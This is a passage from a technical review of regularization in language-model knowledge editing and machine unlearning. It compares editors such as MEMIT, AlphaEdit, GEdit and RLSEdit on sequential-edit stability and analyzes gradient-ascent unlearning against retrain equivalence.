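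BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's cutoff and restores the penalty on $\|\Delta K_0\|^2$. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, success was 89.0% in Llama 3 and 90.3% in Qwen3 with the penalty, and zero in both without it. In GPT-J it was 96.6% with the penalty and 95.9% without. The penalty also makes the weight changes smaller, so the experiment doesn't show that the leak caused the collapse. At a penalty strength of 10,000, success fell again while locality stayed high.

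GEdit makes the cutoff much stricter. It ranks the input directions by how much the sampled keys vary along them and blocks any change in the strongest ones, up to a chosen share of the total variance. At 90%, this protects 9,104 of the 14,336 directions in Llama 3. At some stages of a long run, GEdit disturbed the sampled keys more in total than a MEMIT-based editor, but still had better locality. This is evidence against using $\|\Delta K_0\|^2$ as a measure of harm, because the same total disturbance seems to do more damage in some directions than in others.

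### Trimming the change after solving for it

Other methods take the $\Delta$ an editor has computed and remove part of it. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RECT, which compares each entry of $\Delta$ with the weight it would change. RECT keeps a chosen percentage of entries, those with the largest relative change, and sets the rest to zero. By the paper's measure, this preserves over 94% of the original editing performance. The assumption is that the largest relative changes produce the edit and the remaining entries add little except overfitting.

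PRUNE limits the largest singular values of the weight change, on the assumption that the strong components are the dangerous ones. AdaEdit discards the smallest singular values and is based on a nearly opposite assumption about the right solution, that the weak components are noise.

PRUNE and AdaEdit act on the singular values of $\Delta$, whereas the classical filter acts on those of the keys. Dividing by a small singular value of the keys can produce a large one in $\Delta$, which PRUNE shrinks whether or not the edit needed it. For a single edit by ROME or MEMIT, $\Delta=ru^\top$ has only one nonzero singular value, so PRUNE can only shrink the whole edit and AdaEdit has no weaker component to discard. The two methods can reshape only edits made in batches or changes that have built up over several edits.

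In the two-key example, the exact solution $(0,100)$ also has one singular value. Clipping that value to the length of the ridge solution gives about $(0,4.8)$, and the outputs become 0 and 0.048. Ridge regression comes closer to the targets, with a total squared error of 0.45 compared with 0.91. But clipping leaves the output for the first prompt unchanged, as requested, and misses only the second target. Least squares gives equal weight to unwanted changes and missed edits, but an engineer may well consider one worse than the other.

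Testing each filter on the same editor makes their drawbacks easier to compare. Liu and colleagues did this with HSE, a version of MEMIT that also protects earlier edits, while inserting 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. The table includes SPHERE, which keeps the change out of the strongest directions of the original weights. The success scores are for batches of 20 facts, and the other two columns are for batches of 200.

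| Filter | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 67.9 | 8.6 |
| PRUNE | 81.5 | 62.5 | 9.2 |
| RECT | 80.2 | 60.5 | 9.8 |
| AdaEdit | 79.7 | 58.9 | 9.7 |
| SPHERE | 78.4 | 54.3 | 10.2 |

The unedited model's locality was 14.3%. The editor had lowered it by 5.7 points, and the filters recovered between 0.6 and 1.6 of those points, but they also lowered generality by 5 to 14 points in the batches of 200. The loss was smaller in the batches of 20, where RECT lowered generality by 1.6 points and success by 2.2, and SPHERE lowered them by 3.9 and 4.0.

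PRUNE and AdaEdit remove opposite ends of the spectrum, but their results are fairly similar. One explanation is that both simply make the change smaller. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* describes all four filters as moving between the full update and no update, and finds that they delay collapse by only a few hundred edits.

Restricting an edit doesn't have to reduce generality, however. GEdit, which puts its restriction into the objective before solving, scored 70.8% on generality in the batches of 200, slightly above the unfiltered editor. Solving under a restriction allows a search for the best edit within it, whereas a filter applied afterwards can't compensate for what it removed.

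### Rotating the weights

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, multiply the weight matrix instead of adding to it. Their method, MOSE, replaces $W_0$ with $QW_0$, where $Q$ is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. It chooses $Q$ to minimize

$$\lambda\|QW_0K_0-W_0K_0\|_F^2+\|QW_0K-V\|_F^2 .$$

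This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a closed-form solution. The matrix $A=[\sqrt\lambda\,W_0K_0,\;W_0K]$ contains the current outputs, and $B=[\sqrt\lambda\,W_0K_0,\;V]$ contains the desired ones. If the singular value decomposition of $BA^\top$ is $U\Sigma Z^\top$, then the solution is $Q=UZ^\top$.

Since $Q$ preserves lengths, $QW_0$ has the same singular values as $W_0$, so its norm and condition number stay the same after any number of edits. Both grow substantially under additive methods such as ROME and MEMIT. Xu and colleagues report that, across three models, this method performs 12.08% better in sequential editing than existing methods and retains 95.73% of the models' general abilities.

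But this restriction severely limits the edits MOSE can make. The output $QW_0k$ must be as long as $W_0k$, so if $v$ is twice as long as the current output, the edited output misses $v$ by at least half of $v$'s length. The angle between any two outputs can't change either. $Q$ also acts only on outputs, so it can't separate two keys that $W_0$ maps to the same vector. Llama 3's matrix maps keys with 14,336 entries to outputs with 4,096, which leaves at least 10,240 dimensions of key differences that an additive edit can use but MOSE can't.

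It's also not clear that the norm and condition number of $W$ are the right things to preserve. An edit's sensitivity depends on the condition number of the keys, not that of $W$. Xu and colleagues illustrate their idea by multiplying a layer by random orthogonal matrices, which leaves the norm and condition number of $W$ unchanged. But a random rotation of a layer's output would almost certainly ruin the model, because later layers depend on the signals' original directions. MOSE presumably protects the model through the first term of its objective, which favors a $Q$ that leaves the sampled outputs nearly unchanged.

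### How to choose λ

Too little regularization leaves the edits unstable, and too much stops them from working. Liu and colleagues ran GEdit on Llama 3 and CounterFact at five fixed strengths:

| Strength | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 66.1 | 41.2 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 72.8 | 60.9 | 5.2 |
| 15,000 | 76.3 | 61.5 | 7.4 |
| 20,000 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 | 38.6 | 27.4 | 16.7 |

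Locality keeps rising as regularization gets stronger, while success and generality peak at intermediate strengths. Both are lower under weak regularization, probably because the edits damage one another over a long run. The best strength also varied with the editor, model and dataset. The MEMIT-based HSE failed completely on the same model and dataset at every strength up to 20,000, but reached 40.2% success at 50,000.

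Inverse-problem theory has several rules for choosing $\lambda$. *Regularização, aprendizagem profunda e interdisciplinaridade em problemas inversos mal-postos* (2025) describes two of them. The discrepancy principle, due to Morozov, applies when the size $\delta$ of the measurement error is known, and picks the $\lambda$ for which

$$\|Ax_\lambda-y\|=\delta .$$

Fitting the data more closely than their own error means fitting noise. Generalized cross-validation estimates which $\lambda$ would best predict a measurement left out of the fit, and it doesn't require a known error level. A third rule, the L-curve, plots the size of the solution against the misfit for many values of $\lambda$, on logarithmic axes. When the plot looks like an L, the corner marks the point beyond which a slightly better fit requires a much larger solution.

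In practice, editing methods mostly reuse a default $\lambda$. *AnyEdit++* (2026), a method for editing longer texts, still uses MEMIT's 15,000 and estimates $C$ from 100,000 Wikipedia samples. BetaEdit reuses AlphaEdit's default of 10. The two defaults aren't comparable because MEMIT's multiplies $C$ and AlphaEdit's multiplies the identity matrix. The appropriate $\lambda$ for MEMIT also depends on the scale of $C$, so it would have to change if $C$ summed the keys' contributions instead of averaging them.

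The search for $v$ also has regularization settings. *AnyEdit++* limits the search to 20 gradient steps, caps the size of the vector, and adds a penalty with a weight of 0.5. An engineer who tunes only $\lambda$ leaves all of these at values chosen for other models and facts.

GEdit's adaptive version sets the strength $\lambda$ separately for each edit, keeping the ratio $s/\lambda$ at a constant $a$. Here $s$ is the edit's value of $k^\top C^{-1}k$, or its counterpart for the method in use. Every edit then corrects the same fraction of its residual, $a/(1+a)$, which is two-thirds for $a=2$. With $a=1.25$, this raised success over 10,000 edits to GPT-J from 26.7% to 78.1% for HSE and from 54.6% to 77.5% for EMMET. AlphaEdit's success rate barely changed, from 83.7% to 84.1%.

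This is analogous to the discrepancy principle in that both choose $\lambda$ to produce a misfit of a set size, but here no error level determines $a$. The rule replaces tuning $\lambda$ with tuning $a$, which transfers better between models. GEdit's other setting, the share of variance it protects, matters more. On GPT-J, protecting 90% of the variance gave a success rate about 10 points higher than protecting 85% or 95%.

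No one seems to have published a test of the discrepancy principle, generalized cross-validation or the L-curve on knowledge edits. Each would need some adaptation. For example, generalized cross-validation predicts one measurement from the others, but a batch of edits about other people gives no information about Grete Stern's husband.

The discrepancy principle needs a value for $\delta$, but an edit has no measurement error to set it. One possible substitute is how far the layer's output can be from $v$ before the model stops giving the new answer. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues measured such a tolerance by adding random noise to $v$. An editor could raise $\lambda$ until the misfit reached that level. But a ridge penalty pulls the output away from $v$ and back towards the old output, and the tolerance in that direction may well be smaller than for random noise.

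For one edit, the L-curve can't help. The misfit and the disturbance to the sampled keys are

$$m=\frac{\lambda}{s+\lambda}\,\|r\|,\qquad D=\frac{\sqrt s}{s+\lambda}\,\|r\|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{\|r\|-m}{\sqrt s}.$$

Each unit of added misfit therefore reduces the disturbance by the same amount, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The trade-off is a straight line on linear axes, so it has no corner to indicate a good choice of $\lambda$. An L-shaped curve requires several singular values of very different sizes, which a batch containing nearly parallel keys would have.

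### Locality as resolution

In the late 1960s, the geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert studied what can be inferred about the Earth's interior from measurements at its surface. A finite set of measurements can't determine the density at one exact depth, only an average over a range of depths. Narrowing the range improves the resolution but magnifies the effect of measurement errors, so one has to choose a balance between the two.

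The ridge solution for the two keys has a similar structure. If the wanted changes are $y_1$ and $y_2$, the layer actually produces

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.52&0.48\\0.48&0.52\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y_1\\y_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each prompt gets a blend of the change requested for it and the change requested for its neighbor. An exact fit would make the matrix the identity, so each prompt would get only the change requested for it, but the weights would be 20 times larger and 20 times more sensitive to errors.

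The matrix is exact, but interpreting it in Backus and Gilbert's terms is an analogy. They averaged over depths in a planet that has a true density. Here the averaging is over prompts, and there is no true weight change corresponding to that density.

The analogy suggests that a single locality score mixes two effects. Stronger regularization worsens resolution, which harms prompts whose keys lie close to an edited key. In the example, the first prompt should not change, but it shifts by 0.48 under ridge. Stronger regularization also shrinks the weights, which reduces unwanted changes to inputs far from the edited keys. The input $(0,1)$ shifts by 100 under the exact fit and by 4.8 under ridge. In GEdit's five runs, locality rose steadily with $\lambda$, so large weights probably did more damage there than poor resolution. The scores don't separate near prompts from far ones, so some loss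 of resolution is still possible.

For a single MEMIT edit, $\lambda$ has no effect on resolution. The edit changes the output for the edited key by $s/(s+\lambda)$ times the residual, and the output for another key $k'$ by $k^\top C^{-1}k'/(s+\lambda)$ times the residual. The ratio between these changes is the same for every $\lambda$, so a stronger penalty weakens the edit and its side effects in equal proportion. To make the edit more selective, the engineer has to change $C$ or the key.

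The two problems also have different goals. For a given level of error, Backus and Gilbert always preferred a narrower range of depths, but an editor wants some blending because the edit should also apply to the question "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"

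## Sequential editing: how errors add up over thousands of corrections

A model's owner rarely knows every correction in advance. In March, one user reports that the model names the wrong husband for Grete Stern. In May, another reports a wrong birth date, and the second edit starts from weights that the first has changed. Even if each edit is well regularized, their combined change to the weights can still damage the model.

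### One edit at a time or all together

Suppose a layer has one output and two weights. The first edit should raise the output for the key $(1,0)$ by 1, and the second should keep the output for the key $(1,1)$ at its original level. The smallest weight change for the first edit is $(1,0)$, which also raises the second output by 1. The smallest change that reverses this increase is $(-0.5,-0.5)$. The total change is then $(0.5,-0.5)$, which restores the second output but removes half of the first correction. Solving for both edits together gives $(1,-1)$, which makes both outputs correct.

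Alternating between the two edits would also converge to $(1,-1)$. This is Kaczmarz's method, which some tomography software uses to reconstruct an image one beam at a time. But a sequential editor normally processes each edit only once.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues sort sequential editors by how they treat earlier edits. Let $r_j=v_j-W_0k_j$ be the residual of edit $j$ under the original weights, and let $A_j=\lambda C+\sum_{i\le j}k_ik_i^\top$. The total weight change after edit $j$ is then one of these:

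$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ignores earlier edits:}\quad &\Delta_j=\Delta_{j-1}+r_jk_j^\top(\lambda C+k_jk_j^\top)^{-1}\\
\text{protects earlier edits:}\quad &\Delta_j=\Delta_{j-1}+r_jk_j^\top A_j^{-1}\\
\text{batch-equivalent:}\quad &\Delta_j=\Delta_{j-1}+(r_j-\Delta_{j-1}k_j)\,k_j^\top A_j^{-1}
\end{aligned}$$

Applying MEMIT repeatedly gives the first formula. AlphaEdit's sequential form protects earlier edits by adding their keys to the regularizer.

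The batch-equivalent formula reproduces, after every edit, the ridge solution for all the edits so far. That solution satisfies $\Delta_jA_j=\sum_{i\le j}r_ik_i^\top$, so

$$\Delta_jA_j=\Delta_{j-1}A_{j-1}+r_jk_j^\top=\Delta_{j-1}(A_j-k_jk_j^\top)+r_jk_j^\top,$$

and multiplying by $A_j^{-1}$ gives the formula. This is an identity, known in signal processing as recursive least squares. The editor only has to store $W_0$ and one square matrix, about 1 GB per layer in Llama 3 8B, however many edits it makes.

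The term $r_j-\Delta_{j-1}k_j$ equals $v_j-W_{j-1}k_j$, the residual after the earlier edits. An editor that protects earlier edits and computes its residual this way is therefore already batch-equivalent, provided the keys and values are the same.

### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues also proved upper bounds on the norm of the edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They assume that no residual is longer than $b_r$ and no key longer than $b_k$. They also assume that the keys cover every direction, so that the average of $k_ik_i^\top$ has no eigenvalue below some $\alpha>0$. If $c$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\lambda C$, then $t$ edits add at most the following to the norm:

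| Editor | Bound | At 10,000 edits, with a coefficient of 1 | One-weight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | $\frac{b_r}{2\sqrt c}\,t$ | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Protects earlier edits | $\frac{b_rb_k}{\alpha}(1+\ln t)$ | about 10 | 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | $\frac{b_rb_k}{\alpha}$ | 1 | 0.9999 |

An editor that ignores earlier edits can add up to $b_r/(2\sqrt c)$ at each step, and this bound does not shrink with later edits. When the regularizer includes earlier keys, $A_j$ grows in proportion to $j$, so step $j$ adds at most $b_rb_k/(\alpha j)$ and the total grows at most logarithmically. In the batch solution, the combined residuals and keys grow in proportion to $t$, but so does the matrix that divides them, so the solution stays bounded. Filtering each change afterwards, as RECT and PRUNE do, does not change these growth rates.

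The last column comes from an example with a single weight, where $\lambda C=1$, every key is 1, and the target output for every edit is 1 higher than the original model's output. The batch-equivalent editor raises the output by almost exactly 1 in total. An editor that ignores earlier edits raises it by another 0.5 with each edit, so the output ends up 5,000 too high.

This example depends on measuring every residual under the original weights. If the editor measured the residuals under the current weights, they would shrink towards zero and the growth would stop. Linear growth would then require targets that keep moving away, which can happen if each search for $v$ starts from an already damaged model.

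The assumption about key coverage is more of a problem. The proof applies it to the edited keys, but 10,000 keys can't span the 14,336 dimensions of a key in Llama 3 or the 16,384 in GPT-J. The edited keys therefore leave some directions uncovered, so the logarithmic and constant bounds don't follow at this scale.

*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument that doesn't require such coverage. The best solution can't have a higher loss than leaving the weights unchanged, which has a loss of $\sum\|r_i\|^2$. For the batch-equivalent editor, this gives $\|\Delta_t\|_F\le b_r\sqrt{t/c}$, which is at most 100 after 10,000 edits if $b_r=c=1$.

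This kind of growth does occur when the keys are perpendicular. In that case, with unit keys, unit residuals and $\lambda C=I$, all three formulas give the same weight change, and its norm is 50 after 10,000 edits. The advantage of batch-equivalent editing therefore comes entirely from overlaps between keys. The overlaps between keys for different subjects are small on average, but they can add up over thousands of edits.

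The assumption of bounded residuals also fails near a collapse, where it matters most. Liu and colleagues point out that keys and residuals can grow along with the weights, so the norm's sudden growth near a collapse doesn't contradict the bounds. For the same reason, the bounds can't rule out a collapse.

### 10,000 edits, one at a time

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B on 10,000 edits made one at a time. They used three versions each of MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit: one that ignored earlier edits, one that protected them, and one that was batch-equivalent. The versions that ignored earlier edits typically degraded within a few hundred edits. The protecting versions lasted for thousands, and the batch-equivalent versions remained usable through all 10,000.

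After 6,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, batch-equivalent MEMIT had a success rate of 96.4%, compared with 64.6% for HSE, which protects earlier edits. On zsRE, their success rates were nearly equal, at 97.7% and 97.8%.

The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT gave these results for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last column is the norm of the matrix in the first edited layer.

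| Edits | Success | Generality | Locality | MMLU | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 170 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 193 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 212 |

Success fell because the same matrices had to fit more facts under the same penalty. Making the edits in sequence didn't cause the drop, since solving all 10,000 together also gave 91.3%. Accumulation also isn't the main reason for the low generality, because nearly half of the paraphrases already failed at 1,000 edits.

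The locality of 8.8% may overstate the damage, because this is again the strict score that requires the dataset's original answer as the top prediction. Liu and colleagues report no score for unedited Qwen3-8B, but their results for Llama 3 include SERAC, a method that leaves the weights alone and failed to make a single edit in this test. It scored 21.6%, so even an essentially untouched model can score low.

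We therefore know that Qwen3-8B's locality fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, but not how much it fell over the first 1,000. SERAC's result also illustrates a warning from Zhang and colleagues that a model can score well on neighboring facts simply because the edits failed.

The drop in MMLU is probably too small to interpret. All the general-ability scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each test had about 200 questions, so two points would be about four questions. The score also fell to 70.5% at 6,000 edits and returned to 72.5% at 7,000.

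The norm in the first edited layer was still rising at the end, but by only 3 over the last 1,000 edits, compared with 7 between edits 1,000 and 2,000. In three of the other four layers, it rose by at most 12 over the whole period. This is far from a collapse, but the constant limit in the theorem isn't visible yet in the first layer.

### Rounding errors and several layers

Sequential and batch editing give the same result in exact arithmetic. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the edited weights on Qwen3-8B in single precision. The first updates both $A_j^{-1}$ and the weights from their previous values. The second recomputes the inverse each time but still updates the weights from their previous values. The third keeps only running sums and recomputes the whole weight change from $W_0$.

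| Computation | CounterFact, 2,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch editing | 97.6 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Updates inverse and weights | 95.3 | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Recomputes inverse, updates weights | 96.9 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Recomputes everything | 97.6 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

Rounding errors alone lower the fully recursive version's success rate on CounterFact by ten points, because each update carries over the errors from the previous one. This version made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in about 9 hours, compared with 15 to 18 hours for the standard editors. However, the 91.3% reported for Qwen3-8B matches the result of the slower version, which recomputes everything.

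The identity also holds only if the keys and residuals are fixed, which the editor can guarantee by always computing them with the original model. This works for one layer, or for several layers with independent targets, as in the main experiments. The usual multi-layer version of MEMIT breaks this assumption because changing layer 4 changes the keys that enter layer 5, so the sums stored for layer 5 were computed from keys that the model no longer produces.

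In a test of this case with 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, success on zsRE was 91.3% for batch editing and 88.8% for sequential editing with values $v$ computed from the original model. Computing each $v$ with the current, already edited model raised sequential success to 98.3%. On CounterFact, the three figures were 92.1%, 89.7% and 93.8%. The batch solution is optimal for values fixed in advance, but a search on the current model can choose values that compensate for earlier edits.

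### A recursive editor with an extra size penalty

Wang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same recursion with their editor, RLSEdit. It minimizes

$$\sum_{i\le t}\|WK_i-V_i\|_F^2+\lambda^2\|W-W_0\|_F^2+\mu^2\|WK_0-V_0\|_F^2,$$

where $K_i$ and $V_i$ hold the keys and values of batch $i$. The only new term is the middle one, which penalizes the total size of the weight change. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) had already reported that the norms of edited matrices in Llama 3 8B kept growing. Its editor, ENCORE, constrains that norm and made 10,000 edits while maintaining the model's performance on other tasks.

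Wang and colleagues also made 10,000 CounterFact edits, but in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 100 times. On Llama 3 8B, RLSEdit had a success rate of 89.9%, compared with 66.8% for AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5-7B, RLSEdit's success rate was 94.5% and AlphaEdit's was 94.1%, but AlphaEdit was about two points better on both generality and locality. These scores can't be compared with those of Liu and colleagues. MEMIT scored close to 50% on success, generality and locality on Llama 3, which is what a broken model would get if the tests only compared the probabilities of the old and new answers.

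In one example from a programming test, Llama 3 had to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. After 4,000 AlphaEdit edits, the function also accepted pairs exactly at the threshold. After 8,000, it compared each number with itself and so nearly always returned "true", and after 10,000 the output was no longer code. With RLSEdit, the function was correct at every checkpoint.

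RLSEdit loses some of its older edits. After all 10,000 edits, its success rate was 71.2% on the first 500 facts and 81.3% on the first 4,000. The objective can't explain this, because least squares gives the same answer whatever the order of the edits. A more likely cause is that RLSEdit edits five layers, and changes to the lower layers alter the keys in the layers above. Rounding may also contribute.

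The extra size penalty helped only one of the two models. Qwen2.5 did best with $\lambda=0$, which removes the penalty and the direct bound it places on the size of the weight change. The term that preserves the sampled keys mattered more, because removing it could make the linear system ill-conditioned.

### Half a million edits

The editors in *More Edits, More Stable* have lasted through many more edits, although they don't store individual past keys. For each edit, they take the key and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which indicates how the output should change. They subtract the running mean over all edits so far, divide by the running standard deviation, and use the result in a ridge regression for the current batch alone. The paper calls this lifelong normalization.

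In the classification above, such an editor's regularizer does not account for earlier edits, so the total change can grow linearly in the worst case. The paper proves that the expected size of each update is bounded, and that updates for unrelated edits become perpendicular on average, which makes them add up more slowly. For example, 500,000 edits in batches of 100 produce 5,000 updates. If each update had length 1, their sum would have length 5,000 if they all pointed the same way, but only about 71 if they were all perpendicular to each other.

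The proof assumes that changes in the distribution of gradients shrink slightly faster than $1/t$. As evidence, the paper shows that running estimates of the distribution's mean and covariance soon barely change. This is weak support, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of a running average, so the estimates would settle even if the gradients kept drifting.

The measured results are more convincing. StableEdit, the paper's own editor, estimates the full covariance and begins with a few warm-up edits. On Llama 3 8B and WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of facts from Wikidata, its success rate was 81.2% after 17,000 edits and 72.4% after 500,000. Later edits also worked better when the editor had processed the earlier ones than when it started halfway through the sequence. Warm-up edits about unrelated medical facts worked about as well as relevant ones, which fits the explanation that the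 editor mainly needs good estimates of the gradients' scale.

Locality was 45.2% after 17,000 edits, higher than the unedited model's 38.9%. The score must measure correct answers, because no edited model could score higher than the unedited one if it measured whether answers stayed the same. The edits therefore apparently helped the model answer this type of question, and this gain could hide harm to other behavior.

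In the paper's test on Mistral-7B, removing the normalization made the edits too small to have any effect. Success was 39.13%, compared with 39.14% for the unedited model, and the other scores were also almost identical. The paper describes this as a dramatic collapse, although the model performed about as well as it did before editing. A fairer test of whether normalization prevents damage would compare normalized and unnormalized updates of the same size.

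### Weight editing compared with retrieval

An owner can store corrections as text and add the relevant ones to the prompt instead of editing the weights. Ren and colleagues compared editors with one such system, a simple one called SCR, after 1, 10 and 100 edits and after a full dataset. The models answered in free text, and another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether the meaning was right.

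These are the results on zsRE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model trained for step-by-step reasoning. Portability is again the score for an edit's consequences.

| Method | Success, single edits | Portability, single edits | Success, sequential | Generality, sequential | Locality, sequential | Portability, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
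| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 4.0 | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR scored far higher on success, generality and portability, and kept the unedited model's locality. It also beat every weight editor on the other models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit reached 69.5% success after the full dataset, but only 8.6% portability. The reasoning model is also difficult to edit because it may still recall the old fact while it reasons, even though an edit can make the right next word likely.

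Ren and colleagues didn't test a batch-equivalent editor. Such an editor might have avoided ROME's collapse, but it couldn't have closed the gap to SCR. AlphaEdit was already 42 points behind SCR after a single edit, where batch-equivalent and ordinary editing are the same. AlphaEdit's success also didn't fall in the sequential test, so accumulated error can't explain that gap.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, who also tested IKE, a method that adds worked examples to the prompt. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the scores were:

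| Method | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |

Here the weight editor was 20 points better on paraphrases. This may be a weakness of IKE rather than of prompting in general, since SCR did very well on paraphrases in the other study. The test also checks only the model's top prediction, and it doesn't cover portability, where weight editors did worst against SCR.

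For an owner who only needs correct answers, this evidence favors retrieval, at least where slower responses are acceptable. Searching the store and processing a longer prompt add time to every query, whereas an edited model runs as fast as before. Ren and colleagues don't rule out weight editing under careful constraints or with better regularization. Retrieval also leaves the old information in the weights, which may not matter for a fact about Grete Stern's husband but makes it unsuitable when the owner has to remove someone's private data.

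## Unlearning: a defined target that the forget set alone cannot reach

A developer who has to remove someone's private data has a better-defined goal than one who corrects a wrong fact. Retrain equivalence compares the unlearned network, with weights $\theta_u$, to one trained on the retain set alone, with weights $\theta_r$. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the gap by the average squared difference between the two networks' predictions on $m$ test inputs, and require it to be small:

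$$\operatorname{dist}(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|f_{\theta_u}(x_i)-f_{\theta_r}(x_i)\|^2\le\varepsilon .$$

An edit has no $\theta_r$ from which to measure such an error.

The retrained network also shows how much to forget. TOFU, a common benchmark, has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) asked models what genre one of these authors, Hina Ameen, writes in. The original model answered "geology", as in its training data. A model retrained without the data about her answered "horror", a wrong but reasonable guess. An unlearned model that produces gibberish has lost the fact, but it doesn't behave like the retrained model.

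### Why the forget set isn't enough

Most practical unlearning methods for large language models are local, meaning they use only gradients computed on the forget set, so the compute they need doesn't depend on the size of the retain set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by increasing the loss on the forget set. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) and its simpler variant SimNPO scale down the gradient as the unwanted answer becomes unlikely.

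A model with one weight shows what these methods are missing. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of the training numbers, which is 5, and someone withdraws the number 9. Retraining on the remaining numbers would give a weight of 4.56 if there were originally ten numbers, and 4.96 if there were 100. The original weight and the withdrawn number are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those two can find the retrained weight. Gradient ascent correctly moves the weight away from 9, but the forget set doesn't determine how far it should go.

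In Hadamard's terms, the retrained weight exists, but the information given to a local method doesn't determine it uniquely. Yu and colleagues prove that gradient ascent is also unstable.

### Two training orders and one retrained model

Their theorem concerns linear models, which predict $\theta\cdot x$, with more weights than training examples. Training has two stages, one on dataset $A$ and one on dataset $B$, and each stage minimizes

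$$\|X\theta-y\|^2+\mu\|\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2,$$

where $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ holds the weights from the previous stage. One model trains on $A$ and then $B$, and the other on $B$ and then $A$. Both have seen the same data, but with probability 1 they end up with different weights.

Both models then unlearn a forget set of $k$ examples with inputs $X_U$ and targets $y_U$. A step of gradient ascent on the average squared error, with step size $\eta$, is

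$$\theta_t=(I+M)\,\theta_{t-1}-b,\qquad M=c\,X_U^\top X_U,\quad b=c\,X_U^\top y_U,\quad c=2\eta/k .$$

Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps. When we subtract one model's update from the other's, $b$ cancels, and

$$d_t=(I+M)\,d_{t-1}=(I+M)^t d_0 .$$

No eigenvalue of $M$ is negative. Along directions that the forget inputs don't use, $M$ is zero and the difference stays the same. Along the others it grows exponentially. Yu and colleagues show that the predictions also diverge. After enough steps,

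$$\operatorname{dist}(\theta^{AB}_t,\theta^{BA}_t)\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2\|Pd_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

Here $P$ projects onto the directions the forget inputs use, $\rho>0$ is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of $M$ in those directions, and $\sigma>0$ measures how visible those directions are in the test inputs. If both models were within $\varepsilon$ of the retrained model, they would be within $4\varepsilon$ of each other, so when the bound exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one of them is not within $\varepsilon$ of the retrained model.

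Suppose a model has a single weight, the forget set has one input and one target, both equal to 1, and the step size makes $M=0.1$. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from 1 by 1.1, so 50 steps multiply it by about 117. If the two training orders leave the weight at 0.99 and 1.01, 50 steps move it to −0.17 and 2.17. If the retrained weight is 0.4, the first model passes it after about 43 steps, so stopping then would help. The second model moves away from 0.4 from the first step, so no stopping rule can bring it to 0.4.

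Ordinary gradient descent on the same loss is stable. It replaces $I+M$ with $I-M$, so with the same step size each step multiplies the difference by 0.9, leaving about 0.5% of it after 50 steps. This is Landweber iteration, which inverse-problem theory uses as a regularization method. Stopping it after $T$ steps has almost the same effect as a ridge penalty. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, note that the two fit each direction to within a factor of two of each other if the penalty is $1/(\eta T)$ and the steps are small enough. Stopping gradient ascent early only limits the damage, because the squared error has no maximum for the iteration to approach.

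Retraining in stages also depends on the order, so each model should arguably have its own retrained reference. Gradient ascent would still fail this test, because two fixed references stay the same distance apart while the unlearned models keep diverging. A stronger objection is that the theorem covers only gradient ascent on linear models, and only after enough steps, whereas developers usually stop after a few because longer runs ruin the model. The proof also never uses the assumption that the models learned the forget set, so the result is more about gradient ascent than about forgetting.

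### Four training orders in Llama and Qwen

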